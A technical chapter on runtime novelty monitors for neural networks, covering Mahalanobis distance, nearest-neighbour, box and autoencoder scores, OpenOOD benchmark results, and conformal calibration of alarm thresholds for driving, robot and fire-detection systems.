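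Leverage cannot detect a gap in the data. If ten of the compounds weighed about 250 and the other ten about 350, a new compound weighing 300 would have the lowest possible leverage, although no training compound resembled it. This may not matter much for a straight line, which has data on both sides of the gap, but a neural network can behave quite differently there.

### Image properties and Mahalanobis distance

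For images, the simplest features are ones that engineers can name, such as brightness, saturation and the other two properties for which Dario and colleagues fit curves. If *Fₖ(x)* is the share of training images that the fitted curve places below image *x* on property *k*, a simple novelty score is

*s(x)* = maxₖ |2*Fₖ(x)* − 1|

which is 0 for an image at the median of every property and close to 1 for one that is extreme in any. The monitor stores a few parameters per curve, needs one pass over the pixels, and can report which property set off the alarm. It has no information about content. A photograph of a supermarket aisle could match a street scene in all four properties.

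It also treats the properties separately. Suppose that brightness and saturation in the pedestrian detector's training images are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.9, because sunny scenes are both bright and colourful. Image A is bright and colourful, at (2, 2), while image B is bright but washed out, at (2, −2), as a street in thick fog might be. Both images are two standard deviations from the mean on each property, so with Gaussian curves both score 0.95.

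*Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. For features *z* with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

*D*² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

With two standardised features and correlation ρ, this becomes

*D*² = (*z₁*² − 2ρ*z₁z₂* + *z₂*²) / (1 − ρ²)

For image A, *D*² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2, so *D* is about 2.1. For image B, *D*² = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, so *D* is about 8.9. Each property of the foggy image is ordinary on its own, but the combination is very unusual.

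Leverage is the same measure on a different scale. For a regression with an intercept, *h* = 1/*n* + *D*²/(*n* − 1). If the figures above came from 100 images, A would have a leverage of 0.05 and B a leverage of 0.82. The warning value for a regression with three parameters would be 0.09.

Monitors for neural networks usually apply Mahalanobis distance to the activations of a late hidden layer. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which developers compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean. For a layer of 512 neurons and ten classes, the monitor stores ten means of 512 numbers each and a 512 × 512 matrix. These take up about a megabyte, regardless of how many images were used to compute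 them. Scoring takes a few matrix multiplications.

This compact description assumes that each class forms a single elliptical cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Yahiaoui and colleagues warn that activations in deep networks may not satisfy this assumption. If night-time pedestrians form a separate cloud far from the daytime one, the class mean lies between the two or, if only 3% of the images were taken at night, almost inside the daytime cloud. The night images then look novel even though the network was trained on them, and points in the empty space between the clouds look more familiar than they should.

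### Stored examples and reconstruction

Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid assumptions about shape by keeping the training features themselves. A common score is the distance to the *k*-th closest stored example:

*s(x)* = ‖*z* − *z₍ₖ₎*‖

where developers usually first scale every feature list to length one. Shahbazi and Asudeh used the same quantity on tables of attributes; here it applies to network activations. A separate cloud of night images causes no difficulty, because a new night image has other night images close by.

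Storing 512 activations for each of 100,000 images takes about 200 megabytes, and the figure grows with the dataset. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that the monitor also needs an index over the stored features, which developers must update when the reference data changes. The choice of *k* matters most for rare cases. With *k* = 1, a single unusual image in the training set makes everything near it look familiar. With *k* = 50, a group that has only 20 training images, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs, will tend to look novel, because the fiftieth neighbour of any new member lies outside the group.

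Autoencoders store the training data in yet another form, as the weights of a network. One part of the network, *f*, compresses the input, another part, *g*, rebuilds it, and the score is the reconstruction error:

*s(x)* = ‖*x* − *g(f(x))*‖²

An autoencoder trained to reconstruct street scenes should reconstruct images of anything else poorly. A monitor that uses this reconstruction error needs no stored examples, but it has to run a second network on every frame. It can also miss strange but simple images. For example, an autoencoder may accurately reconstruct a uniformly grey frame from a blocked camera because the frame contains so little detail.

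For this reason, reconstruction error is often used as one of several signals. Cheng and colleagues describe a design by Hendrycks and Gimpel in which a small additional network takes the classifier's internal features, its output probabilities and the reconstruction error as input. This network learns from both ordinary and out-of-distribution examples, so its developers have to decide in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Detectors that store only a summary of the training data need out-of-distribution examples only for choosing or testing a threshold.

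### Boxes around neuron activations

The box monitor introduced earlier records the smallest and largest value of each neuron. This single box is a crude summary, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) refine in *Outside the Box*. They run the training images through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and sort their activations by class. They then cluster similar activations within each class and draw a box around each cluster. At run time, the monitor compares a new input's activations only with the boxes of the predicted class. If the network predicts "cyclist" but the activations fall inside a pedestrian box and no cyclist box, the monitor rejects the prediction.

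Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example in which two neurons take the values (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5) on three training images, and (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) on two more. A single box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. It includes the point (0.9, 0.9), which is far from all five. Drawing one box around the first three points and another around the last two gives [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], which together cover an eighth of the single box's area and exclude (0.9, 0.9).

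Boxes need little memory or computation. Each stores two numbers per neuron, however many images it encloses, and a new training image either leaves a box unchanged or enlarges it. Henzinger and colleagues contrast this with the likelihoods that Bishop used, which take a lot of computation. On a laptop, they needed about 159 seconds to cluster the activations of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 8 seconds to construct the boxes and 2 seconds to check 10,000 new images. They also tried octagons, which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons and so fit correlated activations more closely. Checking with octagons took 121 seconds, and octagons on one layer still detected fewer novelties and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers.

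Another lightweight summary records only which neurons are on or off. Developers store the on/off patterns from training, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of neurons. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried an early version on a layer of 84 neurons, because that version encoded all the patterns in one logical formula. According to Cheng and colleagues, later versions store the patterns as plain arrays and use graphics processors to compare them in parallel.

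The guarantees of a box monitor depend on whether its boxes have *converged*, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with converged boxes accepts every correct prediction, so every alarm is genuine. A false alarm therefore shows that the training data was too sparse for the boxes to converge. However, convergence cannot be proved from a finite dataset. The boxes had not converged for German traffic signs, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so Henzinger and colleagues formed coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%, a margin that the recorded activations do not determine.

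A box can also be too large, because the most extreme examples set its limits. Hodge and colleagues mention a rare traffic sign that appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it. Even one such image will stretch a box to include it, unless developers leave out the images that the network got wrong. Wu and colleagues use those images to draw a second set of boxes around the activations that accompanied wrong answers. Their monitor accepts an input that falls only in boxes from correct answers, marks it as uncertain if it also falls in a box from wrong answers, and rejects everything else. A large overlap between the two sets suggests either that the boxes are too big or that the network doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at that layer.

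A plain box monitor only accepts or rejects, which makes it hard to tune or to compare with other detectors. Yahiaoui and colleagues turn it into a score. For each box of the predicted class, they either count the features that fall outside their interval or add up how far outside they fall:

count = min over boxes *c* of the number of features *i* with *φᵢ(x)* outside [*L_ci*, *U_ci*]

distance = min over boxes *c* of Σᵢ max(*L_ci* − *φᵢ(x)*, 0, *φᵢ(x)* − *U_ci*)

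where *φᵢ(x)* is the value of feature *i*, and *L_ci* and *U_ci* are its limits in box *c*. The point (0.9, 0.9) violates one limit of each small box in the example, by 0.7 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Its count is 1 and its distance 0.6.

When the network is unsure of the class, comparing the input with only one class's boxes is unreliable. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore also compute the score for every class and average the scores, weighted by the network's probabilities. If an input violates 2 limits of the best pedestrian box and 12 of the best cyclist box, and the network gives the two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%, the weighted average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6. Averaging made little difference on a simple ten-class task but helped a great deal with 1,000 classes.

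### How the choice of features limits detection

These detectors all compute their scores from features rather than from the input itself, so two inputs with the same features get the same score, whatever distance the developers use. The choice of features determines which differences can count as novel.

Scaling features to length one makes the activations (0.2, 0.4) and (2, 4) identical. Yahiaoui and colleagues scale most of their features this way and acknowledge that it makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in overall magnitude. Their summaries of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, also discard position. For each filter, they record the share of locations where it responds and its lowest and highest response, but not where these occur. A pedestrian floating at the top of the frame could therefore produce much the same features as one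 on the road. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps track of position. Its developers divide the image into regions and record where labelled objects appear in the training data and how large they are. The monitor raises an alarm when a detected object has a location or size that is not in this record.

Yahiaoui and colleagues added earlier layers to a box monitor one at a time and found that layer depth also affects detection. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution (OOD) image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one; guessing gives 50%. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. With features from only the layer just before the output, AUROC was 83.5% for *far* OOD images, such as handwritten digits and textures, and 79.6% for *near* ones, which were photographs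 of other objects. Adding features from three earlier layers raised AUROC to 90.0% for far images but lowered it to 77.1% for near ones.

Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish a handwritten digit from a photograph but not one kind of photographed animal from another. Late layers respond to whatever separates the classes and tend to drop the rest. For the pedestrian detector, developers would naturally use early features to detect fog or a dirty lens, and late features to detect an unfamiliar kind of road user. They can compute statistics for either from the training data, but they cannot tell from it which kind of novelty the car will meet. Retraining the network also changes its features, which makes the stored statistics obsolete.

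Another weakness of scores that estimate a probability density is that a strange input can have a high density. Suppose a monitor uses 1,000 independent features, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. A typical training input has a squared distance from the mean of about 1,000, since each feature contributes about 1. An input with every feature at zero has the highest density, about *e*⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical input, but no training input looks like it. Similarly, the average of 100,000 street scenes is a grey blur, and that blur would have the highest density of any image under a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Mahalanobis distance has the same flaw, because the mean has a distance of zero. Developers can guard against this by also raising an alarm when the distance is suspiciously low.

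Even the ranking of two inputs by density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a sensor reading of 1 has a density of 0.02 and a reading of 10 has a density of 0.01. The reading of 10 is more novel because its density is lower. If the developers record the natural logarithm of the reading instead, each density is multiplied by the reading, giving 0.02 and 0.10, and the reading of 1 becomes more novel, even though both versions contain the same information.

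### How detectors compare on a current benchmark

Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their box scores with other detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that tests every detector on the same pretrained classifiers. In its largest test, the classifier recognises ImageNet's 1,000 object types. The far OOD images come from three other collections, including one of textures and one of plant and animal species. The near OOD images come from two collections chosen to resemble ImageNet more closely. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

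| Detector | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 85.2 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 73.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3 | 55.4 | 92.6 | 79.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 86.4 | 77.0 | 92.6 | 80.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 71.1 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| Boxes, combined count | 95.1 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 82.3 |
| ASH | 95.7 | 78.2 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
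| SCALE | 96.5 | 81.4 | – | – |

Relative Mahalanobis distance is a stronger variant of Mahalanobis distance. ASH and SCALE modify the network's activations as it runs so that its confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. They do not measure distance from stored training data.

Changing the classifier alters the results more than most changes of detector do. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing on near OOD images with ResNet-50, but with the transformer it beats nearest neighbours by five points. ASH drops from second best on far OOD images with ResNet-50 to roughly chance with the transformer. A team that chose its detector from the ResNet columns and then moved to a transformer could end up with an almost useless monitor. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that no method has consistently performed best on every dataset and architecture. They also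 developed one of the competing detectors, which is a reason to treat small differences with caution.

AUROC can make a detector look more usable than it is. OpenOOD also reports the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. On far images with ResNet-50, this rate was 17% for SCALE, 22% for the combined box count, 34% for nearest neighbours and 63% for Mahalanobis distance. On near images, the rates were 60%, 66%, 71% and 85%, in the same order. Even at 60%, a detector checking ten camera frames a second would raise about six false alarms every second on an ordinary road.

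Scores based on stored training statistics do not always beat the network's own confidence. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the highest class probability, which needs no stored statistics, had an AUROC of 80.3%. The best distance-based score, one of the combined box scores, also had 80.3%, and nearest neighbours had 80.2%. Distance from the training data helped much more on the far-OOD images in the same test, where the combined box count had an AUROC of 88.7% and the highest class probability had 77.8%.

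OpenOOD also makes the task simpler than it is on a road. It labels an image as OOD when it comes from a different collection, so every image is clearly in or out of distribution. The 3,000 night scenes among the pedestrian detector's 100,000 training images have no such label, and a ranking of novelty detectors on OpenOOD doesn't show which would handle them best.

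## Setting the alarm threshold

Developers usually set the alarm threshold from a *false-alarm budget*, the highest false-alarm rate they will accept. With a budget of 1%, they want the score that only 1% of acceptable inputs exceed, called the 0.99 quantile. They have to estimate it from a sample of scores, and the training set is usually the largest sample they have.

### Why training scores mislead

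Training examples are a poor sample for setting the threshold because the developers fitted the monitor's statistics, and usually the network too, to those same examples. The problem is most extreme for a nearest-neighbour monitor. Each training image is in the store, so with *k* = 1 its distance is zero, and any threshold above zero appears to cause no false alarms. The problem is milder for autoencoders, because training reduces reconstruction errors directly on the training images but only indirectly on new ones.

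The size of the error is easy to calculate for Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a monitor uses 512 activations that follow a Gaussian distribution, and its developers estimate the mean and covariance from 5,000 training images. The squared distances of those images average almost exactly 512, because the covariance matrix comes from the same images. New images from the same distribution had no influence on the matrix, and their squared distances average about 571. If the developers want a 1% false-alarm rate and set the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of the training scores, which is about 585, roughly 35% of new images will exceed it.

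With 100,000 training images, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, so the error is worst for monitors with many features and few examples. But the calculation covers only the monitor's own statistics. If the network has partly memorised its training images, their activations may differ from those of new images, and a better covariance estimate does not correct this difference.

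### Fitting a curve to the scores

An early monitor for self-driving cars, SelfOracle, used training scores in a different way. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained an autoencoder on frames from normal driving and fitted a smooth curve to its reconstruction errors. They assumed that the error at each pixel is roughly Gaussian, in which case the average squared error of a frame roughly follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers. The threshold for a false-alarm budget ε is then

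θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε)

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores that the fitted curve places below *x*. In one of their examples, the fitted curve has a mean error of 0.038. A budget of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a budget of 0.01% puts it at about 0.086.

A curve fitted to the scores can set thresholds for alarm budgets too small to estimate by counting. For example, 1,000 scores are too few to locate a 0.01% tail directly. But the threshold then depends on the shape of the curve in the far tail, where there are few scores to check it against.

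Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, their best autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of short driving windows under normal conditions. With a 1% target, it did so in 0.2%. They took the match at 5% as support for the gamma curve, but the test is loose because the curve describes single frames, whereas they smoothed the scores and counted alarms over windows of 30 frames. The test laps also used the same three tracks as the training laps, which may have hidden the bias of training scores.

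Adding darkness, rain, snow or fog raised the false-alarm rates to 11.9% and 5.2%. The monitor warned of 77% of the crashes and departures from the road at the first threshold and 56% at the second. Another autoencoder, with its threshold set in the same way for the 1% budget, raised no alarms and so missed all 526 windows that preceded such an event. A false-alarm rate well below the budget is therefore also a warning sign, because the threshold may be too high to catch anything.

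### Split conformal calibration

Developers can avoid both the bias of training scores and the need for a curve by holding some data back. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the method, called *split conformal* calibration. The developers divide their ordinary data in two, build the score from one part, and compute scores for the other part, the calibration set. For *N* calibration scores and a budget α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

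*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*N* + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule to set a novelty threshold. With 999 calibration scores and a 1% budget, *k* = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

This can be proved by sorting the score of one new, ordinary input together with the 999 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score only if it lands in one of the top ten, which has probability 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this figure. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or how the network works.

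An equivalent rule gives each new input *x* a *p-value*:

*p(x)* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s(x)*) / (*N* + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when *p(x)* is at most α. If nine of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 1% and the alarm sounds, but if ten are, the p-value is 1.1% and the alarm does not sound. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) points out that a p-value has the same meaning whichever score it comes from, so developers can use it to compare scores with different scales.

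The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave every image a random score would satisfy it but catch 1% of failures.

It also requires the calibration cases to be independent of the training data and exchangeable with the cases in deployment. Video easily violates the second condition. At 30 frames a second, 999 consecutive frames show 33 seconds of one street in one kind of weather, so they provide little more information than one observation. One frame from each of 999 drives would be far better. If conditions later change, developers have to recalibrate or use a threshold that adapts during deployment, which a later section describes.

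Unusual cases that slip into the calibration set make the monitor less sensitive. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why this contamination makes conformal tests conservative, meaning that they raise fewer false alarms than the budget allows. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration images came from a camera with a fogged lens and have the 20 highest scores. The threshold, set at the 990th smallest score, is then the eleventh lowest of those 20, and the monitor will miss about half of all images from fogged lenses. Developers therefore have to clean the calibration set, but if they also remove acceptable images that look odd, the real false-alarm rate will exceed the budget.

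### The spread between calibration sets

The 1% in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. The one set they do draw may lead to a higher or lower false-alarm rate. Novello and colleagues give the distribution of the real rate, which is Beta(10, 990) for 999 scores and a 1% budget. Nine out of ten calibration sets lead to a rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 46% of all sets lead to a rate above 1%.

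Novello and colleagues checked this on a large collection of photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, and measured the actual false-alarm rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. The measured rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how an unlucky calibration set affects every later decision in the same direction. If its scores are unusually low, the p-values of all new inputs tend to be low too, and a fleet that uses the resulting threshold will have too many false alarms until someone replaces the threshold. Sharing a calibration set also distorts tests that combine p-values, such as Fisher's test, which judges whether a batch contains anything unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that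 if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, the test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that a guarantee on average does not show how large a calibration set developers need. They can calculate the size from the Beta distribution, which *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) recommends for planning data collection. With 9,999 scores instead of 999, nine out of ten calibration sets give a rate between 0.84% and 1.17%.

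Developers who cannot collect more data can choose a higher threshold. If they use the 995th smallest of the 999 scores, the real false-alarm rate stays at or below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 0.5%, but the monitor catches fewer failures. Bates and colleagues derive a more general correction that holds for all budgets at once, so developers can still change the budget after seeing the scores.

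### What a false-alarm budget means in use

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% per frame would give about 1,080 false alarms an hour. They would come in bursts, since neighbouring frames look alike, but no driver would tolerate them. Limiting false alarms to one in ten hours means allowing one in about 1.08 million frames. To calibrate such a threshold directly, developers would need more than a million exchangeable scores.

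The value of an alarm also depends on how common failures are. Suppose one case in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. A million cases include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

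where π is the share of cases that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the share only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its original value.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use this formula to tell operators how likely an alarm is to be real. They monitor robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their robots failed far more often than once in 10,000 attempts, and the formula gave lower bounds of 58% to 71% on the share of alarms that were real. If the same monitor were used on a more reliable robot, a smaller share of its alarms would be real.

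When people review cases in batches, such as a day's recordings, developers can more directly control the share of flagged cases that are false alarms. Statisticians call the average of this share the *false discovery rate*. In the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, developers choose a target rate *q* and sort the *m* p-values in the batch. They find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and flag the *k* cases with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps the false discovery rate within the target, again on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of false alarms in one particular set of flagged cases.

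Rare failures remain hard to flag. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with a target of 10%, the procedure then flags either no cases or at least 100. To flag just one harmful case, developers would need at least 99,999 calibration scores. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it can't be used for immediate decisions, such as whether a car should brake.

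### Thresholds for whole episodes

Robotics researchers often set the false-alarm budget per *episode*, which is one complete attempt at a task. A per-frame budget is a poor guide to how many episodes will have a false alarm. If an episode has 300 frames, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 95% of normal episodes will have at least one false alarm. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but developers cannot calculate it from the per-frame rate.

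Developers can treat each episode as a single case. They record the highest score in each successful calibration episode and apply the conformal rule to these maxima. The monitor raises an alarm during an episode exactly when the episode's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the rule limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the episode. With 199 successful episodes and a 5% limit on that chance, the threshold is the 190th smallest maximum.

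*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies this idea to robots that repeatedly plan a short sequence of movements. Successive plans overlap in time, and the monitor adds up how much they differ where they overlap. Because this running total never falls, the final total is also the highest. Agia sets the threshold at a quantile of the final totals from successful runs and proves that the chance of a false alarm at any point in a similar run stays within the budget. The drawback is that the threshold stays fixed while the total grows, so if a robot turns erratic in its first seconds, the alarm won't sound until the total reaches nearly a whole run's worth.

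A threshold that changes during the episode can react sooner. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, set it at each moment *t* to

ζₜ = μₜ + *b*ₜ

where μₜ is the average score of successful calibration episodes at that moment and *b*ₜ is a margin. The margins together keep the false-alarm rate for whole episodes within the budget.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) calibrate the margin in *Robot-WATCHDOG* on each episode's largest deviation from the average. They call the resulting error rate approximate because they use the plain quantile, without the "+ 1" in the conformal rule. The difference is noticeable for small calibration sets. With 20 episodes and a 10% error budget, the plain quantile is the 18th smallest value, which a new episode exceeds with probability 3/21, or 14%. The conformal rule uses the 19th, which lowers the probability to 2/21,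 or 9.5%.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested how often such thresholds meet their false-alarm targets. In 14 runs, which differed in the held-out tasks or the random split of the data, they set the threshold from the maxima of successful episodes. On new attempts at familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate met its target in only 57% to 71% of the runs, depending on the target. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average across calibration sets, not to each one. On tasks absent from the calibration data, where exchangeability fails, the false-alarm rate met its target in at most 21% of the runs.

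Driving has no natural episodes, but developers could treat each trip as one. If they allow false alarms on 1% of trips, a car that makes two trips a day would have a false alarm about every 50 days. Developers would need at least 99 uneventful trips for calibration, similar in length to those in deployment, because the score has more chances to cross the threshold on a longer trip.

### Several checks at once

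Many systems run several monitors and respond if any of them raises an alarm. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, applies three novelty checks to census and credit records. Each check is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, and a record has to pass all three. Ali notes that each check has its own false-alarm guarantee but that none covers the three together. The combined rate is 15% if their false alarms never coincide, 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide.

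Agia's robots also have a second detector, a vision-language model that checks from the video whether the robot is making progress. Either detector can stop the robot, but the proof covers only the first.

*TMT* (2026) detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a robot misbehave. It uses two checks, either of which can raise the alarm, and sets one check's threshold slightly above the 0.99 quantile of the maxima from normal episodes. In tests against three kinds of attack, *TMT* reports false-alarm rates of 0.57%, 8.57% and 0%. The tests used unfamiliar tasks, so the 8.57% may come from the change of tasks as well as from the second check.

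The safest way to limit the total false-alarm rate is to divide the limit among the checks. Three checks held to a third of a percent each cannot exceed 1% together, however their alarms overlap, but each threshold then needs at least 299 calibration scores. Developers can also merge the checks into one score, such as the smallest of the three p-values, and calibrate that score on a further set of held-out data. This accounts for the actual overlap and usually allows lower thresholds. Requiring all the checks to raise an alarm keeps the false-alarm rate below the smallest of their separate limits, but a single check that misses a failure then suppresses the alarm.

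### Rare groups and separate thresholds

A monitor can stay within its overall budget and still raise too many false alarms on a small group of cases. If wheelchair users appear in 0.5% of acceptable street images, the monitor could raise an alarm on all of those images and use only half of a 1% budget.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured a similar gap in missed fires rather than false alarms. Sandireddy set the thresholds of two camera-based detectors to catch 95% of all images showing fire or smoke. Both detectors met the target overall and caught more than 99% of images showing fire and smoke together, but they caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of images showing smoke alone. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the shortfall affects the cases where an early warning would help most.

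One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. A 1% budget requires at least 99 scores per group. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score, which is unreliable because the real rate can easily lie anywhere between 0.05% and 3%. Thresholds are much steadier with 999 scores per group, but if only 3% of images show night scenes, developers need about 33,300 calibration images to get 999 night images, unless they collect those specially. Separate thresholds for all 144 combinations in the pedestrian detector's attribute table would take at least 14,256 calibration images with 99 scores per group, or 143,856 with 999.

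The monitor must also be able to identify which group a new case belongs to. It can use a clock to distinguish day from night, but a fire detector cannot select a threshold specific to smoke before it has detected smoke. Its developers can instead calibrate a threshold for each kind of fire image and apply the lowest one to every image, though this causes more false alarms.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) instead uses group information to give more weight to cases from places, times or groups in which unusual cases are common. Because this weighting treats test cases differently, ordinary exchangeability no longer holds. The method therefore pairs each test case with a held-out normal case and requires only that the two be exchangeable with each other. It needs as many of these extra normal cases as there are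 test cases, and it controls the false discovery rate for a batch rather than the false-alarm rate within each group.

Equal false-alarm rates are not always desirable. In the opening example, the overall threshold flags a third of night images, whereas a separate night threshold with a 1% false-alarm budget would flag only the darkest 1%. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms at night, when the pedestrian detector is likely to be weakest.

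### Calibrating on failures

To control the share of failures that a monitor misses, developers need examples of failure. Sandireddy applies the conformal argument to the other end of the scale. The score measures how confident the detector is that an image shows fire or smoke, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold. For *n* calibration images that do show fire or smoke and an accepted miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, with

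*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 such images and a 5% target, *k* is 50, and a new fire image scores below the threshold with a probability of at most 50/1,000.

A fixed threshold gives no such control. At the common setting of 0.5, one of Sandireddy's detectors missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. With calibrated thresholds, the average miss rate over 200 random splits of the data was at or just below each target (10%, 5% and 1%) for both detectors. Calibration did not control the false-alarm rate, which was 1.2% to 3.0% for the 5% target and 6.7% to 21.9% for the 1% target. The false-alarm rate rises so steeply because the detectors found nothing in some of the images, and the threshold must fall almost to zero to catch the weakest detections in the rest.

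Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold on both successful and failed episodes. They test whether each candidate threshold keeps false alarms on successful episodes below one target and catches enough failed episodes, before the failure occurs, to meet another. They use a threshold only if statistical tests show with 90% confidence that it meets both targets. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold.

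The number of recorded failures limits what such a test can show. Suppose the target is to catch 80% of failures. A threshold that catches only 80% would still catch all of ten recorded failures 10.7% of the time, so even a perfect result on ten failures falls short of 90% confidence. With 50 failures, a simple test at that confidence level would require the monitor to catch at least 45.

Depending on the target, Podolinsky and colleagues' method found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs. In the remaining runs, both targets held on every set of new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of these runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. These rates are much higher than the 21% for thresholds set from successes alone, but part of the difference may come from leaving out the hardest runs. The guarantee does not cover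 unfamiliar tasks, because neither the successes nor the failures there are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

The choice of calibration data therefore determines which error a threshold controls.

| Method | Calibration data | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of training scores | Training examples | Nothing reliably; false alarms usually exceed the budget |
| Fitted curve | Training or held-out scores, and an assumed shape | False-alarm rate, if the shape is right |
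| Split conformal | Held-out normal cases | False-alarm rate, on average over calibration sets |
| Stricter conformal threshold | Held-out normal cases | False-alarm rate, with a stated confidence |
| Episode maxima | Complete successful episodes | Chance of any false alarm in an episode |
| Group thresholds | Held-out normal cases from every group | False-alarm rate within each group |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Held-out normal cases, and a batch to test | Average share of alarms that are false |
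| Conformal on failures | Examples of failure | Missed-failure rate |
| Joint calibration | Successes and failures | False-alarm and missed-failure rates |

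## Why unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are not the same

A threshold set on held-out normal data controls how often a monitor rejects familiar inputs, but not how many wrong answers get through. A model can be right about an input unlike anything in its training data and wrong about one that closely resembles it, so a monitor derived only from training data tracks errors indirectly.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

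Guérin and colleagues, who proposed model scope as the target for monitors, compare two ideal detectors. A perfect monitor would reject exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong, while a perfect OOD detector would reject exactly those outside the training distribution. The OOD detector would therefore needlessly reject unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

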